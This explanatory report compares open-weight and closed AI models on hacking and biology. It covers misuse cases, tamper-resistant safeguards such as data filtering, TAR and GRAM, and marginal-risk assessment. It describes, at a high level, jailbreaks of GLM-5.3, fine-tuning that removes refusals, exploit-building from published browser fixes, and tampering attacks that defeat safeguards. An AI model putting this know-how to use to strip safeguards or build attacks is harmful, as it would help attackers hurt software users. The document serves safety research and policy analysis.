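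The study has several weaknesses, most of which AISI acknowledges. The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI has only a few such networks, so it treats the results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

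A lag measured in months can also hide the size of the gap in ability. GLM-5.2 was "four months behind" only in the sense that it matched the best models of February 2026. In April, two months before it came out, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded. By July, the best American models reached step 28.5 of The Last Ones on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

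### What defenders can do with the lag

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, their developers can offer it to defenders first and monitor other users for misuse. Once an open model catches up, attackers can use the ability without being monitored.

Anthropic tried to use this period. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). But users aren't protected until they receive a fix, and the fix itself can help attackers. When programmers publish a fix for open-source software, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, which is still present in the software of users who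 haven't received the update.

Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this interval. They gave it the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped in its Firefox browser, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. For the most recent versions, the flaw revealed by a published fix was not enough, so the model combined it with another that nobody had made public. The researchers reported this second flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it.

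The $1,000 excludes setup costs. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. They spent about the same on Google Chrome but never broke in. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall, but the experiment shows that part of the preparation time between publishing a fix and delivering it disappears. They advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and to update more often than once a week, the current pace for both browsers.

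Preparation time also does little for defenders who cannot get the best closed models. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the limits on access to Mythos, arguing that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced tools too. That is a reasonable complaint about whom Anthropic chose to give access, but publishing the weights gives the tool to those volunteers and to anyone who wants to attack their software on the same day.

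### Has the lag shortened since July?

Three Chinese models have advanced the frontier of open-weight capabilities since GLM-5.2. Moonshot announced one of them, Kimi K3, on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it before Moonshot released the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones and completed every step in one of ten runs. The best closed models had completed every step in six or seven of ten.

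K3 did worse on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. A model gets credit for each stage it completes towards a working exploit. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

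One success in ten attempts is still a problem if an attacker can easily try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, the chance is 65 per cent after ten attempts and 90 per cent after 22. These figures are rough because the estimate of p rests on a single success, and failed attempts on a real network might alert someone. AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

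GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 17 September CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Twelve days later Anthropic published an analysis that appears to be the report by "an American frontier AI developer" that the House committees cite. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. If the two models are equally good, the lag between them was less than five months.

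Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so its comparison needs outside support. Several outside testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance but place it further behind the frontier than Anthropic does. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw it complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but behind the leaders. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Building exploits may be GLM-5.3's strongest skill. Irregular had already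 observed in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that open models lack reliability over long operations more than they lack knowledge of security.

The newest result suggests that open-weight models are improving against stronger defences too. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it did about as well as Anthropic's model, from June, on three new simulated networks. These networks have defences that The Last Ones lacks, including real-time antivirus software and fully updated machines. On one network, K3.1 Pro finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That difference is too small to rank them, and neither finished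 the hardest network.

K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's requests. Yet AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said in October it had reduced the model's offensive abilities before release. Either the reduction was small or the original model was even better at hacking.

The table lists the main measurements. Where a tester named a matching closed model but gave no lag, the figure is the time between the two models' releases.

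| Measured by | Ability | Open models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | Leading models, January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | Open models generally | 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Barry, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 to 5 |
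| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 on average |

The lag in hacking is shorter than in 2025, but it has not clearly shortened since July, and AISI says it has "broadly held". The House committees write that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity, a claim that AISI's results support but Barry's do not.

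Some of the disagreement comes from the method. The essay *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky result, and that closed models have more chances of one because testers usually run more of them. It also raises the question of which date a lag applies to. The four months between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 measure how long February's best abilities stayed closed, but don't predict how long the abilities that closed models gained in June will stay closed.

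A steady lag is not very reassuring when the best closed models are improving this fast. Lyptus Research estimates that the length of hacking task a model can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It also estimates the lag at 5.7 months, so open models should manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. But open models match each doubling less than half a year later. In spring 2026 Anthropic thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and by December anyone with enough hardware could download a model that performs like its successor.

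### Biology

Public tests of open models in biology are much cruder. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biology questions and recorded how often it answered and how much relevant detail it gave. It answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed and completely wrong answer would count as a failure of the safeguards. The test therefore does not measure how much the answers would help someone make a weapon. CAISI also left the model's trained refusals in place, and a user who removed them would probably get more answers.

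AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI models outperform doctoral-level experts on some chemistry and biology questions, and it puts the overall lag of open models at four to eight months. That overall lag may not hold for biology, so the two findings do not establish that open models have reached expert level in the field or soon will, though this may be true. AISI's cyber study similarly warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from hacking results. Someone making a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which a written test does not measure.

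Some of the silence may be deliberate, since detailed results could help an attacker. Preparation time is also less useful in biology than in software. Mozilla can repair a browser in days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a population takes far longer, so a five-month lag would leave little time to prepare. The argument for caution therefore rests mostly on how bad an attack could be, and hardly at all on evidence about what any published model can do.

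### Misuse of open and closed models

The most serious publicly known case of misuse occurred in South Korea. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees, relying on public reports, say the attacker used a DeepSeek model to power an open-source tool from China that probes computer systems for weaknesses.

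This is evidence that criminals use open models in serious attacks, but it doesn't establish that the attack depended on published weights. DeepSeek also offers its models through its own service, where it can monitor customers and ban them. Whether publication made a difference depends on whether the attacker ran a private copy and on how much the model contributed, since people broke into banks with automated tools long before language models existed. The same questions arise in any estimate of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do.

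In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that private AI agents could transform the economy of criminal hacking by helping with many of its tasks at once. That economy includes brokers who sell access to victims and marketplaces for attack tools. Saxe imagines criminals managing teams of hacking agents that break into networks and spread through them with only occasional supervision. This is a forecast, though AISI's results make it more believable than it would have been a year earlier.

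Defenders of open release reply that closed models cause harm too. Saxe's examples of such agents come from Anthropic, which has documented criminals and an espionage campaign using Claude, and OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face. These cases rule out any simple claim that closed models are safe. But Anthropic could document the misuse of Claude because it could see the requests passing through its service. Nobody has that view of a model running on a criminal's own machine. A count of known incidents will therefore overstate the harm from closed models relative to open ones.

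People also get round the safeguards on closed models. Fasano and colleagues tried simple techniques for doing this on an open model, GLM-5.3, and a closed one, Claude. The techniques worked between 64 and 100 per cent of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product against a rival's, and more elaborate techniques may well work on Claude. Someone reportedly got round Fable 5's safeguards in June, but Anthropic was able to switch that model off for everyone. Z.ai cannot switch off the copies of GLM-5.3 that other people hold.

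Others can copy a model's abilities even when its weights are private. The House committees say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to distil American models. If distillation explains much of the progress of open models, closed developers could make those models lag further behind their own by policing customers more closely. A thief could also steal the weights and run the model without monitoring or filters, as any downloader can. But a thief has to break into a well-defended company and has good reason to keep the files to himself, whereas a published model is available to every criminal group at once.

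## Can safeguards survive the publication of weights?

Trained refusals are the only one of a developer's usual safeguards that stays in a published model, and they are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. Researchers are therefore looking for safeguards that hold even when the person running the model wants to misuse it, a property they call tamper resistance.

Enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so a developer can only hope to make misuse expensive. Misuse only has to cost as much as training an equally capable model, since an attacker who could afford that would have no use for the published one.

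### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model's training data never covered a subject, an attacker has to teach it that subject instead of just removing its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology. The team, mainly from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and UK AISI, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, keeping the design the same but varying the training data.

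To build the filter, the team had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. A program then flagged every document in the training data that contained two or more of these terms. For the main part of training, the team dropped all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the total. In one version of the final phase, they used a small classifier on the flagged documents to separate ordinary biology from dangerous biology, which roughly halved the number dropped. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

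The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of expert facts that are close to weapons work but harmless by themselves. A model can beat chance on this test without knowing the subject, since always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent and random guessing scores 25. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

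The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of weapons-related biology, in up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Circuit breaking, one of the best of those later safeguards, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid it but had no effect on the filtered models. Honest users fine-tune models all the time, so they could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident.

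However, filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt containing the information. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper has less need of the model. That is partly true, but a novice may not understand the paper, and language models are especially good at explaining difficult text. However, a model without knowledge of a subject may be bad at searching for the information it needs, as human novices are. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

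Resistance to fine-tuning on 300 million tokens is also less impressive in absolute terms, because that is under a thousandth of the models' training data. Casper and colleagues suggest that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost only tens of dollars. The *Deep Ignorance* team expects getting good data to be the harder part, and notes that WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. But most of the documents the filter removed were on the public web, so an attacker would not have to write everything from scratch.

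Later experiments suggest that better filters can make unwanted capabilities considerably harder to acquire. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

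They also examined the worry that a model ignorant of a subject might not recognise the questions it should refuse. After the same refusal training, the model with medical words removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, because it only had to notice that the subject was unfamiliar. It still answered ordinary questions.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data and regularly adjusted the weights during training to make the models worse at predicting medical text. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

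All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. Casper and colleagues report that a 2025 study of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss found its filtering had been ineffective. It is unclear how well the results apply to specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the usual safeguard for these models. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

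### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

A developer that has already trained a model cannot filter its data without starting again, so a safeguard that it could add afterwards would be much cheaper. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed one called TAR. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then rehearses attacks on it. In each of 750 rounds, the training program fine-tunes the model as an attacker would and measures how much dangerous knowledge comes back. It then changes the original weights, θ, so that the same attack would work less well. The program is looking for weights that minimise

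λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

Here L₁ is low when an attack fails, E averages over many simulated attacks, and L₂ is low when the model still handles ordinary text well. The two λs set how much general ability the developer is willing to give up for resistance.

The team tried up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, on a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

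| Subject | Dangerous subject, no defence | Dangerous subject, TAR after attacks | Other subjects, no defence | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that TAR "greatly improves tamper-resistance while preserving benign capabilities". Their results supported the first half of that claim, but an average loss of 10.6 percentage points in other subjects is a lot for a developer to accept when its rivals publish models without TAR. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After tampering, 63.9 per cent of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

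The claim has not held up well since. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It tried many settings for each attack and counted only attacks that left the model's general ability mostly intact. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complied with harmful requests, every model reached at least 0.74 under the worst attack. The published TAR model scored 0.12 lower than the undefended one, but its accuracy on a general knowledge test had fallen from about 45 per cent to 18 per cent before any attack, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format.

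*TamperBench* measures refusals, where TAR was weaker in 2024, so it does not directly refute the results in the table. But O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because two other groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues observe that developers of defences like TAR often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while outside testers usually break them within several hundred. Training against a limited set of attacks seems to produce a model that resists mainly those attacks. These defences may still be useful against careless users, since Hossain and colleagues found that some of them, when carefully tuned, substantially reduced the damage from much weaker attacks.

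### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering removes knowledge for everyone, including the vaccine researchers and security staff who need it. A developer that wanted to serve them as well would have to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company AE Studio and Anthropic, tests a method meant to produce both models from one training run. The method, GRAM, adds small modules to every layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. The rest of the network is called the core.

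When the training program reaches a batch of virology text, it runs the text through both the core and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the core only half of the time, so knowledge specific to virology collects mainly in the module. On ordinary text it updates the core, and in a fifth of batches it also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one. Each layer adds up the outputs of its active parts:

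output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. A developer can delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted customers.

The main test used a model with 800 million parameters and four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. For comparison, the team trained five separate models on filtered data, one without any of the four subjects and four with one subject each. GRAM performed about as well as the matching filtered model on the subjects it kept and about as badly on those it lost, and it took a fifth as much training as the five models combined. This remained true in models from 50 million to five billion parameters, and the larger models lost more of the removed subjects.

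GRAM did better than filtering when the team hid half of the subject labels. The filtered models still predicted text on the removed subjects as well as a normal model 85 per cent of the way through its training, while GRAM did only as well as one 60 per cent of the way through. Once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled virology text apparently changes the module more than the core. This tolerance of missing labels is useful because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. Even so, some knowledge of the removed subjects remained in GRAM, although part of the 60 per cent reflects a general grasp of language that helps with any text.

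The evidence that GRAM resists tampering is thinner than the evidence for *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on only half a million tokens, about one six-hundredth as many as *Deep Ignorance* used. GRAM held up about as well as filtering, while fine-tuning mostly reversed an unlearning method applied after training. They did not test how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and their largest model was about 1/560 the size of Kimi K3. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since used the underlying technique with models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it trained small additions to finished models rather than whole models from scratch. *Pristine Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generators and also finds that it works better than removing unsafe concepts after training.

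A developer publishing only one model gains little from GRAM, since filtering gives a similar result with less engineering. GRAM is more useful to a company that wants to sell a complete model and give away a limited one. Even then, the simpler method of training a core on filtered data and adding a small low-rank correction for each subject did about as well in the main test, though GRAM was better when several subjects were switched on together. Anthropic cited the research in July 2026 as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, while arguing that testing should show whether developers can reduce the risk.

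### Biology and hacking

Filtering should work best when the danger lies in precise facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues give this as the reason it worked for biology when other teams' attempts to filter out toxic language had not made models reliably safer. Much of the biology relevant to weapons fits this description, and most users never need it. Hacking depends more on general skill. A model that can find a flaw in a program to repair it can also find one to exploit, and developers cannot remove everything it learned about code without ruining its ability to program. Casper and colleagues therefore list hacking as an open question.

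The experiments have not shown this difference so far. TAR reduced the model's general ability less when applied to cybersecurity than to biosecurity, and brought its score after attacks closer to chance. GRAM matched filtering on average across four subjects, including cybersecurity. But the TAR test used quiz questions about security, the GRAM test measured how well a model predicted the text of research papers, and neither required a model to break into anything. A model could do badly on both and still work out a cyberattack from its knowledge of programming.

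The weakness that *Deep Ignorance* found is also worse for hacking, because the attacker often already has the necessary information. When researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 build attacks on Firefox, they put Mozilla's published fixes in the prompt, where filtering the training data could not have removed them.

In biology, too, useful knowledge overlaps with dangerous knowledge. Knowing how to make vaccines is partly knowing how to make weapons, and Rathi and Radford found that removing medical content from the training data slightly lowered their models' biology scores. Casper and colleagues also cite research in which filtering out narrow scientific topics did not produce a durable safeguard. Filtering probably still suits biology better than hacking, but a proper test would require filtering the training data of a model large enough to hack, then trying the model on something like AISI's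 simulated networks. If so, the most promising safeguard is weakest against hacking, the danger for which there is the most public evidence.

### Disclosure and incentives

Developers of open models say little about such safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. They chose the most popular family from each of the ten leading organisations that October. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, though Alibaba (for Qwen3) and Google (for Gemma 3) wrote no more than three sentences about it. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, a staged release, or ways to trace copies of the model. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. DeepSeek (for DeepSeek-R1) and Z.ai (for GLM-4.5) mentioned none of these measures.

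Outsiders cannot judge a safeguard that a developer has not disclosed, though a developer that reports none may still have used some. The sample is also too old to include Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make a similar complaint about disclosure in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to test it and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Better disclosure would also require better tests, since researchers have not agreed on which kinds of tampering to try or how to measure resistance. Most study fine-tuning, but merging two models or compressing one can also weaken safeguards.

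Developers have little incentive to improve these safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe research on them as a risky investment with a limited reward, because every safeguard eventually fails. A developer that filters its training data pays for the work and may end up with a less useful model, while the benefit goes mostly to people who will never know that an attack was prevented. That benefit is small if attackers can download an unfiltered model of similar ability elsewhere.

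Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a developer might breach its duty of reasonable care if criminals can easily adapt its model to cause serious harm. But to hold the developer liable, a victim would first have to show which model the attacker used. Researchers have developed watermarks that identify a model from its weights or behaviour, but Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable.

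## How can the added risk of a release be judged?

Attackers who can already download a capable model may gain little when a developer publishes another. Researchers and companies try to work out how much a release adds by estimating its marginal risk. For a particular kind of harm over a particular period,

marginal risk = E[harm if the developer publishes the weights] − E[harm if it does not]

E stands for the expected value, the sum of each possible amount of harm multiplied by its probability. The result is negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by experts from 30 countries, described a "high-level consensus" on judging openness by its marginal risk.

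Once a model's weights are public, nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had kept them private. Estimates of the risk without release therefore always depend on assumptions about what attackers would have used instead.

### A framework in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to make those assumptions explicit. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

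1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the increase, perhaps by using open models themselves.
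6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper examines two cases and reaches opposite conclusions. One is fake sexual images of real people. These existed before open image models, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But anyone can fine-tune an open image model on pictures of a person, and many such models run on a phone, so people without technical skill can now make the images. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the available defences weak.

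The other case is finding software flaws automatically, where they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use language models too, and there was no known case of a criminal successfully using an open model for this. That judgment has not held up well, because it relied on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. In 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox. Although the researchers were not criminals, their work provided the kind of evidence required for step 4.

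Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Such a study leaves the marginal risk unknown, and the framework has no rule for whether a developer should publish in the meantime. It also does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Several of the researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but the steps do not favour either side.

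### How the baseline changes the answer

The hardest choice is the baseline, meaning what attackers could use if the developer did not release the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals try to break into hospitals' computers 1,000 times a year and that each success costs $1 million. A developer is deciding whether to publish a model that would raise the success rate to 6 per cent, for an expected harm of $60 million a year.

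| What attackers could use without the release | Success rate | Expected harm | Marginal risk of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional tools, no AI | 2% | $20 million | $40 million |
| Existing open models as well | 5% | $50 million | $10 million |
| Existing closed models as well | 5.8% | $58 million | $2 million |

A developer that publishes only when a release adds less than $5 million would withhold the model under the first two baselines and publish it under the third, even though the model and the criminals are the same in every row.

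Marginal risk is by definition measured against whatever attackers could really use. Comparing the model with a world without AI therefore overstates what this release adds, because it measures the contribution of AI as a whole. The choice between the other two rows depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work. If filters and account bans stopped criminals from getting any useful help from closed models, the third row would be identical to the second and the model would fail. A developer that compares its model with everything a closed model can do assumes that those safeguards have no effect.

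Kapoor and colleagues also suggest comparing open release with a more restricted release of the same model, for instance through a service the developer monitors. Companies often face this choice. The comparison requires an honest estimate of how much misuse the monitored service would allow.

The added risk also depends on timing. Suppose a rival is going to publish an equally capable model in three months. Publishing now adds only three months of harm, or $2.5 million, against the baseline of existing open models, and the model passes. But the rival can reason the same way, and then each company publishes because it expects the other to.

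### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates are little help in judging a model whose refusals anyone can remove. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible and then tested the result.

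They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired behaviour, to make gpt-oss comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general ability did not suffer. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking:

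- The biology version practised using a web browser and trained on expert material, including laboratory procedures into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors for it to find.
- The hacking version trained on 264 puzzles from security competitions, with a command line, standard hacking tools and a browser that blocked sites containing the solutions.

OpenAI compared the results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of its own closed model o3. The table combines results from the study and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Most of the expert scores are demanding, such as the score that only the best fifth of experts reached.

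| Test | Expert score | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, level with the other open models |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | Below the experts, about level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts, above the other open models |
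| Professional-level hacking puzzles | None | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Five simulated computer networks | None | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

OpenAI used these results to judge both absolute and marginal risk. For absolute risk, it asked whether the fine-tuned model reached the level that its safety policy calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level in biology or in hacking. For marginal risk, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could do, and OpenAI published the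 weights.

The marginal risk of gpt-oss fell while OpenAI was testing it, because two other companies published their models first. OpenAI's baseline was initially mainly DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio, a non-profit that tested the models for OpenAI, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Moonshot and Alibaba released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. When OpenAI added them to the comparison, gpt-oss no longer stood out.

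OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models for misuse, so it probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss added. Its biology comparison with o3 tended to understate the addition, because it used a version of o3 that had been trained not to refuse and that the public could not access. Wallace and colleagues treat that version as an upper limit on what an attacker could get out of the ordinary o3, which amounts to assuming that o3's refusals would not hold.

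OpenAI may also have failed to draw out everything gpt-oss could do, since its training sets were small and its tools were basic. Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. It declined to use a stronger method of drawing out the model's abilities in every test because it expected little extra gain.

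As of late 2026, the study's method has held up better than its findings. Without help, none of the models in the study could complete any of the five simulated networks, four of which were easy. Within a year, Kimi K3 had completed the whole attack on AISI's simulated company network once, although the two tests are not directly comparable. An attacker who wants an open model for hacking now has little reason to choose gpt-oss.

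The finding that extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking may not apply to newer models either. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. A model without those weaknesses might gain more from training on hacking.

The marginal-risk half of the test has also become much easier to pass. A developer that compared its model with Kimi K3.1 Pro could release a model far better at hacking than o3 and truthfully report that it added little risk. Only OpenAI's own "High" threshold could rule out such a release, and other developers have no duty to follow it.

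*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes a similar assessment of the company's open-weight model Inkling. The company removed Inkling's refusals, found that the altered model was no more dangerous than existing open models, and had four outside organisations test the original. But it does not report training Inkling to be good at biology or hacking, so its assessment probably came less close to the worst case than OpenAI's did. The company reasoned partly that defenders already face open models at or above Inkling's level. This argument is fair for Inkling, and the next developer to match the best open model will be able to use it too.

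### Small increases that compound

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) objects that risk can grow substantially over many releases even if the marginal risk of each one looks acceptable. Suppose every developer follows a rule that allows a release to raise the risk by up to 5 per cent, and ten developers in turn use the whole allowance. Each starts from the level that the previous one left behind, so the total is

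1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

or 63 per cent more risk than at the start. The fifteenth release takes it past double. Nobody has broken the rule, because each developer compares its model only with those already available. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning in the gpt-oss study and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

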